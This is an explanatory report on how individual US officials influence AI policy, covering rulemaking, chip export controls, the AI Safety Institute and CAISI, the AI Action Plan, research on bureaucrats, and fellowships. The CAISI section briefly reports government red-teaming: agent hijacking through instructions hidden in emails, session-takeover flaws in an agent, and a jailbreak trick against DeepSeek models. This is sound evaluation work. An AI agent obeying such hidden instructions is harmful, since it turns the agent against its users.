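Individual officials have much less freedom than their agencies. Political appointees mostly decide whether an agency acts and what it should achieve, while career staff work out how to achieve it and write most of the text. A junior official usually works on a definition, a threshold, a test or a few paragraphs of justification.

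### The steps of a rule

Rulemaking is the legal procedure an agency uses to turn a statute into binding rules. It often takes more than a year, and a rule can fail at any step.

| Step | What career staff do | What appointees decide | What can stop the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute or presidential order | Advise whether the law allows a rule | Whether to start | No legal power, or no interest at the top |
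| Drafting | Write the text and the reasons for it | Which of the main options to take | An appointee shelves it |
| Legal and economic review | Check the law, estimate costs and benefits | How much legal risk to accept | Lawyers or economists send it back |
| White House review | Collect other agencies' objections, negotiate wording | Whether the agency may publish it | Another agency objects, or the White House returns it |
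| Public comment | Read the comments and draft replies | Whether to change course | Comments expose a serious flaw |
| Final rule | Revise the text | Whether to sign it | A new administration drops it, or Congress overturns it |
| Court challenge | Supply the record and defend it | Whether to appeal if they lose | A judge strikes it down |

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule requiring companies that train the largest AI models to report to it every quarter, including on their safety tests. The rule got as far as public comment. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told Commerce to collect such reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950. An executive order can only direct an agency to use powers that a statute already gives it, so career lawyers had to be confident that the 1950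 law covered AI. Such legal advice has mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

A drafting team usually includes someone who knows the agency's regulations, a lawyer, an economist and technical specialists. Biden's order set the main threshold for the reports at 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, but it let Commerce adjust the details. For example, the order also covered large clusters of computers connected at more than 100 gigabits a second, and the proposal raised that figure to 300. An official who understands data centers can have real influence on a change like this. For bigger choices, the team writes an appointee a memo with several options, so it has some control over what the appointee considers.

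Economists have to analyze the costs and benefits of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. Significant rules then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. OIRA's analysts are mostly career staff, but an appointee runs it. The executive order governing these reviews allows 90 days, but some take far longer. Since February 2025, the FTC and other independent agencies have had to submit their rules too. President Trump has also told agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, which gives appointees a reason to stop a rule before anybody drafts it.

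Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days. Staff have to answer every significant objection, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored one. BIS closed comments on its proposed AI reporting rule in October 2024 but never issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, so no company had to report under the rule.

If a rule becomes final and somebody sues, judges look at the record the agency compiled while making it. The agency usually can't defend the rule with reasons it thought of afterwards. A court may therefore uphold or strike down the rule years later because of a technical memo that a junior official wrote in the first month.

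### Work that needs no rule

Much of the government's AI work doesn't use this procedure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, writes technical standards that companies can choose to follow. In January 2023 it published a framework for managing AI risks, which its staff developed through workshops and several public drafts. Voluntary standards can gain force when others refer to them, as when Colorado's 2024 AI law offered companies a legal defense if they followed the NIST framework.

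Officials who manage research grants write the calls for proposals, choose the reviewers and recommend which projects to fund. The sums for AI vary widely. According to 80,000 Hours, federal departments spent about $69 million on national AI research institutes in 2024 and about $11 billion on autonomous military systems.

Agencies can also set conditions on the AI they buy, which a company must meet to get the contract even if no law requires them. In May 2026 the White House's cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). An engineer who designs such a test could have more effect on a model than a colleague who spends the same year on a proposed rule.

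This work is faster than rulemaking and much easier to undo. An appointee can end a testing program with an email, while repealing a final rule normally means repeating the rulemaking steps.

### How officials made the chip export controls

The controls on AI chips are probably the clearest case of unelected officials changing AI policy. The best account of the controls' origins is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, published in August 2025 and based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. These people had reason to overstate their own role, and the article barely mentions the career staff who drafted the rule.

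Much of the thinking came from one think tank. In early 2019 Jason Matheny became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which had $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder aligned with effective altruism. Three of its scholars made the case for controls in 2020:

- In February, Tarun Chhabra and a coauthor recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they sold advanced AI chips to China.
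- In April, Saif Khan and a coauthor argued for controls on chipmaking equipment, so that China would go on depending on democracies for the best chips.
- In August, Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that the time to restrict China's access to it was running out.

All four men went to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. They started with chipmaking equipment, and one former official recalled that this work began before Biden took office. In 2021 some officials decided that China should lose access to the chips themselves, rather than be kept dependent on American ones. Some had artificial general intelligence in mind, meaning AI that outperforms people at every kind of intellectual work, while others worried about hacking, biological weapons or Chinese hypersonic missiles. So an official who feared advanced AI could find allies who had barely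 thought about it.

The White House group needed the agreement of several cabinet secretaries and the president, and former officials credit Chhabra's skill and persistence with getting it. The group also needed Commerce, which had the legal power to impose controls. Alan Estevez, an appointee, took over BIS in spring 2022 after more than three decades at the Pentagon. Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more products, while Commerce wanted narrower rules that did less damage to American companies. The two sides argued constantly about the scope but agreed that there should be controls.

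Career staff then had to turn the policy into a regulation. On the day BIS released the rule, the law firm ArentFox Schiff joked in *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) that it now understood why the bureau's Regulatory Policy team, which writes its regulations, had been so hard to reach for two weeks. The bureau was very small. In a 2023 New York Times Magazine feature, Palmer put its staff at about 350 agents and officers and its 2022 budget at just over $140 million.

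The rule consisted largely of technical limits. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, it required licenses for equipment going to Chinese factories that made certain advanced processors, memory chips with features of 18 nanometers or less, or flash storage with 128 layers or more. It also created four new classification numbers, which exporters use to check whether a product needs a license. Setting a limit slightly wrong would have either let important machines through or cost American companies sales for no benefit.

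The export control statute lets BIS issue rules without taking comments first and exempts it from most of the usual grounds for a lawsuit. BIS issued the controls on October 7 as an "interim final rule", according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), so they were binding before the public could comment. The government had moved even faster with Nvidia and AMD, the main American designers of AI chips, by sending them letters that required licenses for their best chips. That restriction became public on September 1 (CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*).

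### How the chip controls changed

Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it passed two tests, one for computing performance and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange. In October 2023 BIS dropped the second test and added one based on the chip's size. Rhodium Group's *All In* remarks that few regulators would have revised their thresholds so much within a year. The new rule used two measures:

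- Total processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

Officials who set thresholds for chip controls need to know what a good engineer could build beneath them. The strictest controls applied to chips with a performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A lighter tier started at a performance of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, did 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 814 square millimeters. That gave it a performance of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of 2.9, just outside both tiers.

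BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, it issued a far broader rule that restricted where in the world companies could build large clusters of AI chips. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called that rule complex and ambitious, and expected it to push companies to build more data centers in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

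The Trump administration then restricted the H20 in the spring of 2025. Within a few months, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly lobbied him, Trump agreed to license sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue, an arrangement that WIRED calls legally questionable. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls further with a rule that it would judge applications to sell China more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them.

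Career staff seem to have had little say in these reversals. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that many specialists had left Commerce and that the National Security Council had lost much of its technical expertise. One former official compared this to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Current and former officials said export controls had become less important than trade talks. License approvals had almost stopped, leaving tens of thousands of applications waiting. This also kept chips and tools from Chinese companies, so some exports fell even though nobody had decided to tighten the rules.

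In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the administration applied export controls to AI models themselves (DiMolfetta 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Two weeks later, Commerce let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organizations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. On the same day, OpenAI said it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. The power that BIS staff used for chips in 2022 can now take an AI model off the market within days.

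The 2022 controls are a success for the people who moved from CSET into government, since their research became policy in under three years and most of the controls were still in place in August 2025. But it is unclear how much of this would have happened without these recruits. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with American technology and blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, so further restrictions were likely. The recruits more plausibly account for the rule's focus on AI, its breadth and its timing. They were also already published experts when they took White House jobs, so their record is weak evidence of what a new graduate could do in a junior post at BIS.

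### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

Technical staff who test AI models have influence only if somebody uses the results. The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute at NIST in November 2023 and gave it no power to make rules. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before release. Its staff and their British counterparts then ran pre-release tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

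The staff also improved the tests. In January 2025 they published work on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do harm. The strongest attack in a standard set of tests worked 11 percent of the time, while the strongest of the institute's new attacks worked 81 percent. A company that relied on the old tests would have thought its agent much safer than it was.

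In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks, assess foreign AI and help resist burdensome regulation abroad. Much of the technical work continued. That September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. Together, they would have let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

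The center's position became much less stable in 2026, even as its subject became more important. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job within a week (24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026)). The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026)). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of the center (Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)).

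The center's role changed too. In May 2026 Commerce announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But by June, Hsiao (2026) had described an instruction to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On June 2 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for testing models before release. The order put the National Security Agency in charge of the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Later that month a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, which would make the center harder for an administration to close (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

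In the fall the center got another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, cites a White House official who blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

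ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. Sending results straight to the White House may give a tester more influence over whether a company releases a model, but outside researchers can no longer check the results, and the public won't learn if officials ignore them.

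### Dean Ball and the AI Action Plan

Appointees can also direct agencies without writing a rule. In January 2025 Trump ordered advisers to produce an AI plan within 180 days. Dean Ball had built a following with a newsletter on AI policy while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025 and became the plan's main staff drafter. The White House published the plan on July 23. It recommended more than 90 actions for agencies. Ball left in August to join a think tank.

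The plan recommended, among other things, that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks and study Chinese models. The recommendations were not legally binding, but agencies could see from them what the White House wanted. A career official at CAISI could have suggested the same work, but only through supervisors and appointees at Commerce. Ball could draft recommendations for agencies he didn't work for and take them to the president's senior advisers, who had the final say. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation two months later, Lutnick credited the plan.

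Ball could also argue for the plan in public, both during the job and afterwards. Career officials have to be much more careful about this because they need to keep the trust of the next administration. But Ball could only have had the job under a president whose aims he broadly shared. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 90 percent of White House staff are career civil servants, though they too have to advance the administration's policies, whatever they think of them.

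It is hard to tell how much Ball shaped the plan. The president had ordered it before Ball arrived, more than 10,000 people and organizations sent comments, and three senior advisers were responsible for the result. A different drafter would still have produced a plan that favored fast AI development, though perhaps with less for CAISI to do. Ball also left before agencies had carried out most of the plan. Within a year, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing the kind of evaluation the plan had asked for.

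### How an official can tell whether the work matters

An official can compare an early draft with the published text to see what survived. Surviving wording is better evidence of the official's influence if someone with power tried to remove it, since reviewers often leave text alone because nobody cares about it. The June 2026 order on AI testing changed in several ways before it was signed. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, had floated licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines, but the idea met resistance from the industry and elsewhere in the White House (CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*). Whoever argued for early government access to models got part of what they wanted, since a draft had allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows 30 (LessWrong, *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*).

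A company's response can be better evidence of whether the work mattered than the text is. OpenAI fixed its agent after CAISI's test. Nvidia redesigned its chips after the 2022 rule, which showed that the rule mattered and had a gap. For a test, the best sign is that somebody made a decision because of the result, such as delaying a release, refusing a license or changing a contract. An official should be able to name the decision and the person who made it. Praise from colleagues and invitations to meetings are much weaker signs, though they may help the official get another job.

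There are warning signs too. A draft may sit with an appointee for months with no decision date, or draw comments only on style. A testing team may never hear what happened to its results. An office may lose the only people who understand a subject, or get a new director every few months.

Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still couldn't establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because the government had already used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. If so, the staff who run the tests may have more power over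 AI companies than the people who write most published rules, but hardly anyone outside government can see how they use it.

The value of preventing a mistake is even harder to judge. An official who talks an appointee out of an unworkable threshold may have done more good than the colleague who drafted it, but neither can be sure whether White House reviewers would have caught the mistake a month later.

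## How much individual officials change what agencies do

An official can't easily tell whether a single memo or threshold mattered. Officials' average effect is easier to measure, as long as many of them do the same job and somebody records the results. Economists have studied people who buy supplies, run benefit offices and oversee rules, and found that individuals affect how cheaply and quickly agencies work. There is much less evidence that individuals change what agencies decide, and none of these studies is about AI.

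### Buying supplies in Russia

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) uses records of 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. It looks only at standard goods bought in online auctions, where the officer's job is to get the lowest price the rules allow. It sorts the goods by the wording of the contracts to compare prices for nearly identical items.

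Russian procurement officers often buy for several schools, hospitals or ministries, so the mover design that Kao and Ji used on House staff also works here. Best and colleagues found about 65,000 cases in which an organization changed officers. When an organization switched from an officer in the worst quarter to one in the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by an average of 18 percent. Prices fell as soon as the new officer took over, and had not been falling before.

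Procurement officers affect prices largely by influencing how many firms compete. One officer buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov rejected a supplier for leaving the height of the sole and heel out of its application. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid within 10 percent of the maximum price.

Best and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the variation in prices to officers and organizations together, but the usual measure gives about 15 percent. They divided the standard deviation of the combined effects (0.49, on a logarithmic scale) by that of prices (1.28). Statisticians normally compare variances, which are the squares of these numbers (0.24 ÷ 1.64). For officers alone, the share is 21 percent by their method and about 4 percent by the usual one.

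A factor that explains four percent of the variance can still be worth a lot of money. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of officers to the level of the 75th percentile would save 4.6 percent of an $86 billion annual procurement budget, or about $4 billion a year.

The effect of a national policy also depended on which officers applied it. At times Russia favored domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85 percent of their bid. The policy lowered prices by 12 percent among the least effective quarter of officers, but by only 0.7 percent among the most effective quarter. The least effective officers had attracted few bidders, so they gained more from the local firms the policy drew in.

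### Managers in Italy and Chile

The Italian social security agency regularly moves managers between offices, partly because an anti-corruption law requires those in the main offices to rotate every five years. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia 2022) uses these moves to separate the manager's effect from the office's. The study covers 494 offices from 2011 to 2017 and measures output as claims processed per worker, giving more weight to claims that take longer.

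A manager one standard deviation better than average raised an office's productivity by 10 percent. In a draft of the paper, Fenizia attributes 9 percent of the variation in productivity to managers, about a third of the share attributed to lasting differences between offices. Most of the gain came from older workers retiring when a good manager took over, which left fewer people doing the same amount of work, without a drop in quality. These managers couldn't fire anyone and had little power to hire, but they decided who did which tasks. On average they were 54 and had spent 27 years in the civil service.

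Results for hospital chiefs are mixed. Janke and colleagues (2019), cited by Fenizia, concluded that the chief executives of large public hospitals in the UK could not systematically improve performance. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) found that deaths in Chile's public hospitals fell by 8 percent after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for hospital chiefs. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Hiring a different kind of person may matter more than swapping one experienced executive for another.

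*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) uses deaths among certain employees as a source of unplanned changes in the competence of US federal offices. More competent offices had fewer delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiated contracts. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the difference, so an official's effectiveness may depend partly on their colleagues.

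### Officials who disagree with the president

Someone who joins an agency because of concern about AI may later serve an administration that doesn't share it. The best evidence on such mismatches comes from *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023), which linked the personnel records of most federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with party registration in voter rolls. The share of Democrats among political appointees was 49 percentage points higher under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones, but it hardly changed among career civil servants. Party also made no noticeable difference to career civil servants' pay or promotion. The data ends well before the second Trump administration.

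Spenkuch and colleagues followed more than 15,000 procurement officers through changes of president. The average contract cost 18.6 percent more than its initial value. When the president came from the other party, the same officer's overruns were about 1.1 percentage points larger, or $11,000 on a $1 million contract. The effect was concentrated in contracts of at least $25,000, where officers have more discretion.

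Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that agencies gave these officers harder work. In a government survey, officials said they put in more effort and identified more with their agency's mission when their party held the White House. Low morale therefore seems a more likely explanation than deliberate resistance. The effect is also small, which should reassure presidents and offer little encouragement to officials who hope to resist them.

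The same research team has since studied officials who, unlike procurement officers, make regulations. *Personnel is Policy* (Bellodi, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) found that agencies often assign even important rules to career officials who don't belong to the president's party. Agency leaders frequently have to choose between an expert and a political ally, and they tend to choose the expert.

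The detailed figures come from a version that Bellodi and colleagues presented in May 2025. It covers 35,657 rules from 1997 to 2023 and the 14,848 officials listed by agencies as contacts for those rules. Bellodi and colleagues identified the party of 56 percent of the officials, and 63 percent of those were Democrats. The table compares rules whose officials all shared the president's party with rules whose officials did not.

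| Outcome | Average | Difference when officials share the president's party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming final in a given month | 3.0% | 0.4 points higher |
| Length of White House review | 71 days | 7 to 8 days shorter |
| Share of public comments opposed to the rule | 36% | 3.8 points lower |
| Average sentence in the regulation | 57.6 words | 1.5 words shorter |
| Chance of a court challenge to a major rule | 25% | 7 to 9 points lower |

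The estimates for court challenges are rough. When Bellodi and colleagues compared the same teams under different presidents, the difference in the rate of challenges rose to 27.5 percentage points, which is more than the average rate among those rules. They found no clear difference in how often agencies withdrew rules.

These officials affected how smoothly rules went through, but the study doesn't measure whether they made the rules stricter or weaker. A rule may be slow because the official is reluctant, because an appointee keeps sending back drafts, or because White House reviewers check the work of a suspected opponent more carefully. The official would have some power over the rule in the first case, but less than usual in the other two.

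*Divided Agencies* (Feinstein and Wood, 2023) describes agencies under both Obama and Trump in which about a third of the staff were at odds with their leaders. Ryan Zinke, the interior secretary in the first Trump administration, complained that 30 percent of his crew was "not loyal to the flag," and some of his staff began to call themselves "the disloyals."

Staff who resist openly can lose influence. Appointees from the same administration said that career staff at the Education Department wrote drafts of politically sensitive rules that could never have survived in court. The appointees ended up writing most of the text themselves. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the staff gave up the part of the process where they normally have the most say.

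### Using procedure to protect a rule

Officials can protect a rule more quietly by using their knowledge of procedure. The president, Congress and the courts can all interfere with a rule, often at an interest group's request. In *Bending the Rules*, Potter argues that officials routinely use the rulemaking process to protect their proposals from such interference, a practice she calls "procedural politicking."

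The rulemaking process gives agency officials many ways to get a proposal past its opponents. An agency can allow 30 days for comments when opponents would like 60, or delay a proposal until a hostile committee chair has left. It can consult likely critics early, to win them over, or as late as the law allows. A long technical justification may satisfy a judge and also discourage a busy congressional aide from reading it.

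Officials' motives for such choices are hard to prove, because most of the choices also have innocent explanations. A long justification may simply mean that the subject is complicated. The tactics help a rule that people in the agency already want, but they can't make an appointee start or sign one. Managers and lawyers usually decide on timing and consultation, while a junior official is more likely to write the justification, which can still matter if the rule ends up in court.

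### Who signs the rules

Another way to look for staff power is to count the rules that staff sign. According to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The real shadow government*, low-level officials or career employees issued 71 percent of the nearly 3,000 rules that the Department of Health and Human Services made from 2001 through 2017. At the department's Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the figure was 98 percent.

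The Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group, made the count to support its argument that the Constitution allows only properly appointed officers to issue binding rules. It wants Congress to stop senior appointees from handing that power to career staff. The foundation's *Deep State Exposed* recounts that in 2018 its lawyers were fighting an FDA rule in court when they discovered that a career official had signed it. Gaziano and Berry, who worked on the case, disclosed in an article about the count that the lawyers were representing vaping retailers.

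Agencies publish the signatures with the rules, so anyone can check them. But the signatures show who had the legal authority to issue a rule, not who decided what it would say. A career official may sign a rule after an appointee and the White House have settled every important point. The count also gives a routine correction the same weight as a rule that reshapes an industry. And the foundation chose a department where it already had a case, so the 71 percent figure can't be applied to the whole government.

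Broader research confirms that career officials hold a lot of formal power. Feinstein and Nou (2022) examined more than 40 years of official notices and found that appointees delegate their legal powers mostly to civil servants and rarely take them back. In 2016, the career supervisor of Alaska's 17-million-acre Tongass National Forest used delegated authority to protect old trees from logging. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou also describe a civil servant at the highway safety agency who exempted 13 lines of vehicles from theft-prevention rules and ended several rulemakings. These officials changed policy directly, but they were senior. Appointees also seem to have political reasons for delegating, so a career official's signature may mean that appointees trust the official or want to avoid blame.

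### Where agencies get their freedom

Political scientists disagree about whether agencies have any real freedom. Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) traces agencies' freedom to their expertise and reputation. Carpenter compared the Post Office, the Agriculture Department and the Interior Department between 1862 and 1928. Mid-level officials in the Post Office and Agriculture became known for solving problems that nobody else could, and they built alliances with businesses, civic groups and members of both parties. This made it politically risky for politicians to refuse them. Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, campaigned against adulterated food for about two decades before Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906. Interior lacked such a reputation and won much less freedom.

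The opposing view is that agencies only seem independent because politicians rarely need to correct them. Congress controls their budgets and can rewrite their powers, and the president picks their leaders. In a 1987 article, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that procedure is also a means of control. Comment periods, for instance, give affected groups time to alert their allies in Congress before a rule is final. On this account, the delays that Potter describes officials exploiting are meant to keep those officials in check.

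The FTC was a test case for whether agencies act independently of Congress. In the 1970s it took on whole industries and proposed limits on television advertising to children. Critics called it out of control, and Congress restricted its powers in 1980. Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that the FTC had been doing what the Senate subcommittee overseeing it wanted, until the subcommittee's membership changed and the new members stopped it.

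The two theories often predict the same behavior. If agency staff know what Congress will accept and never propose anything else, Congress has no reason to step in, and the agency looks independent to an outsider. Loyal congressional aides are hard to distinguish from influential ones for much the same reason.

Each theory may hold in some cases and not others. Gailmard (2023) points out that presidents can't run the executive branch alone, so they have to delegate even when they can appoint and remove the people in charge. Appointees may then let the career staff's views shape policy, or shut the staff out and lose their expertise. Political control is probably tightest on subjects the president follows closely, which now include AI but didn't for most of the 2010s. Carpenter's theory also suggests that agencies need time and stability to build a reputation, and CAISI lost two directors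 in 2026.

### What this means for a junior official working on AI

These findings suggest that a capable junior official can probably make an agency's technical work on AI better and faster, but will change its policy only occasionally.

Junior officials at BIS or CAISI have much less control over results than Russian procurement officers, who run entire auctions, or Italian managers, who decide who in the office does what. This is one reason to be cautious about applying those findings to them. The officials in the study of federal rules are a closer match, but agencies listed them as the contacts for their rules, so many were probably well above entry level.

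People also disagree about whether a given AI rule is good, whereas everyone agrees that paying less for the same boots is better. An official who finishes a rule two months early without changing its content helps someone worried about AI only if the rule is good. An unusually productive official could just as easily speed up a policy that this person thinks is dangerous.

The preference for experts looks encouraging mainly for people who stay in an agency long enough to build a record. In Bellodi and colleagues' study of federal rules, an official with expertise in the subject had about a 7 percent chance of being assigned any particular rule, compared with 0.4 percent for colleagues without it. Sharing the president's party added only about 0.04 percentage points. The researchers measured expertise by whether the official had worked on the same part of the federal regulations, so a machine-learning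 engineer who had just joined the government would have none.

Agencies are also short of capable people. Bednar (2025), in the Stanford Law Review, argues that presidents often fail to carry out their plans because agencies lack the capacity, drawing on a survey of federal executives, 115 million personnel records and more than 5,000 rulemakings. A recruit who can write sound technical rules may therefore help finish one that would otherwise have stalled. But the president still chooses the plans, so extra capacity at CAISI would have served quite different aims in 2024 and 2026.

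Individuals might also matter more in AI policy than these averages suggest. Few officials understand how to test an advanced AI model, and they have hardly any earlier rules to work from, whereas thousands of people know how to buy winter boots and have old contracts to copy. But the White House and the largest companies watch AI policy far more closely than they watch most procurement, which could limit how much one official can change. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

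### What would settle the question

To measure how much individual officials change AI policy, researchers would have to observe the content of that policy. They could collect successive drafts of AI rules and test plans, then ask readers who don't know who worked on them to score how strict each one is on details such as thresholds, exemptions, deadlines and penalties. They would also need to know who proposed each change, including junior staff whose names never appear on the published version, and what those people thought about AI before they were hired. And agencies would have to assign work more or less at random, because otherwise cautious officials might end up on projects where their bosses already wanted caution.

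There aren't enough AI rules for such a study. Suppose officials who worry about AI make rules stricter by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of the officer effect on Russian prices. By a common rule of thumb (16 divided by the square of the effect, or 16 ÷ 0.2²), researchers would need 400 rules from worried officials and another 400 from their colleagues to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Federal agencies have issued far fewer binding rules on AI than that.

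Export licensing is a better place to measure how much individual officials matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles tens of thousands of applications, so researchers could compare how often different officers recommend approving similar sales of AI chips. Economists already study judges and patent examiners this way. Other departments review many of the same applications, so the researchers would have to check whether the final decision followed the officer's recommendation, and then whether that decision changed what the buyer could build. License applications are confidential, so BIS would have to run the study itself or let outsiders see its files.

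## Fellowships, direct hiring and the dispute over outside funding

How soon a newcomer works on AI policy depends a good deal on how they enter government. A graduate who starts as a Senate intern may spend most of the first year on phones and mail, while an engineer on a fellowship can be advising a senator about AI within two or three months. But a private organization pays the engineer, and since 2023 journalists, a watchdog group and a senator have objected that donors could use such fellowships to influence policy.

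### Comparing the ways in

| Route | Who can get in | Time to a post | Likely first duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internship in Congress | Mostly students and recent graduates | Weeks to a few months | Phones, mail, tours, some research |
| Staff job in Congress | Anyone an office trusts, often a former intern | Often weeks once a job opens, but the search can take months | Mail at entry level, bills for a legislative assistant |
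| Civil service job | Mostly US citizens who meet the written requirements | Three months or more, longer with a security clearance | Research, drafting, testing |
| Political appointment | People the administration trusts | Weeks to many months | Drafting and coordination for a senior appointee |
| TechCongress fellowship | US citizens with two years of technical work or a new graduate degree | Seven to nine months from the deadline | Research, letters, hearings |
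| Horizon Fellowship, in government | Usually people with three years' experience or a PhD | About ten months from the deadline | Whatever the host needs |

An internship is the easiest way in for someone with no experience. The work has little to do with policy, but interns hear about vacancies early and can get a reference from people other offices know.

A staff job avoids most of the problems with fellowships. The office pays the salary, so nobody can question a donor's motives, and the aide doesn't need to find another job after a year. The obstacle is that offices often want a legislative assistant who has already worked on Capitol Hill.

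Civil service hiring is slower, averaging about 100 days in recent years. Agencies advertise most jobs on the USAJOBS website, check applicants against the written requirements, rank those who qualify and send the manager a list to interview. For some technical jobs they can skip the ranking. People finishing graduate degrees lost a good route in February 2025, when President Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, which had placed them in agencies for two years. The main attraction of the civil service is that an official can stay through several administrations and build the record of expertise that agencies look for when they decide who will work on a rule.

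Political appointments go to people the White House already knows or hears about from allies. Dean Ball's newsletter helped him become the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan within weeks of joining the White House. Few other routes lead to this much influence so quickly, but this one is open only to people who broadly share the president's aims.

Fellowships let technical specialists skip entry-level jobs, but they are less useful to new college graduates. TechCongress rejects people who have only a bachelor's degree and no full-time work experience, and it doesn't count internships. Horizon accepts recent graduates as junior fellows but places them only in think tanks. Both programs therefore mainly help people who already have expertise, who had the best prospects of direct influence anyway.

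### What TechCongress and Horizon offer

TechCongress is a nonprofit that places engineers, scientists and other technologists in congressional offices. It started with two fellows in 2016 and welcomed 16 in January 2026. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the offices and subjects of 15 of them. Five work for senators, five for representatives and five for House committees. Eight serve Democrats, six serve Republicans, and the fifteenth is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernize the way it tracks its meetings.

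Nine of the 15 fellows cover AI. One covers AI and semiconductors for the majority staff of the House select committee on China, and another covers AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. The fellow in Lori Trahan's office works on consumer protection, mainly privacy, although Trahan is the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. A fellow in an ideal office for AI policy may still end up working on another subject.

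The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, agencies and think tanks. It had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to its early 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. Past hosts include the Commerce Department, the State Department and the Senate Commerce Committee.

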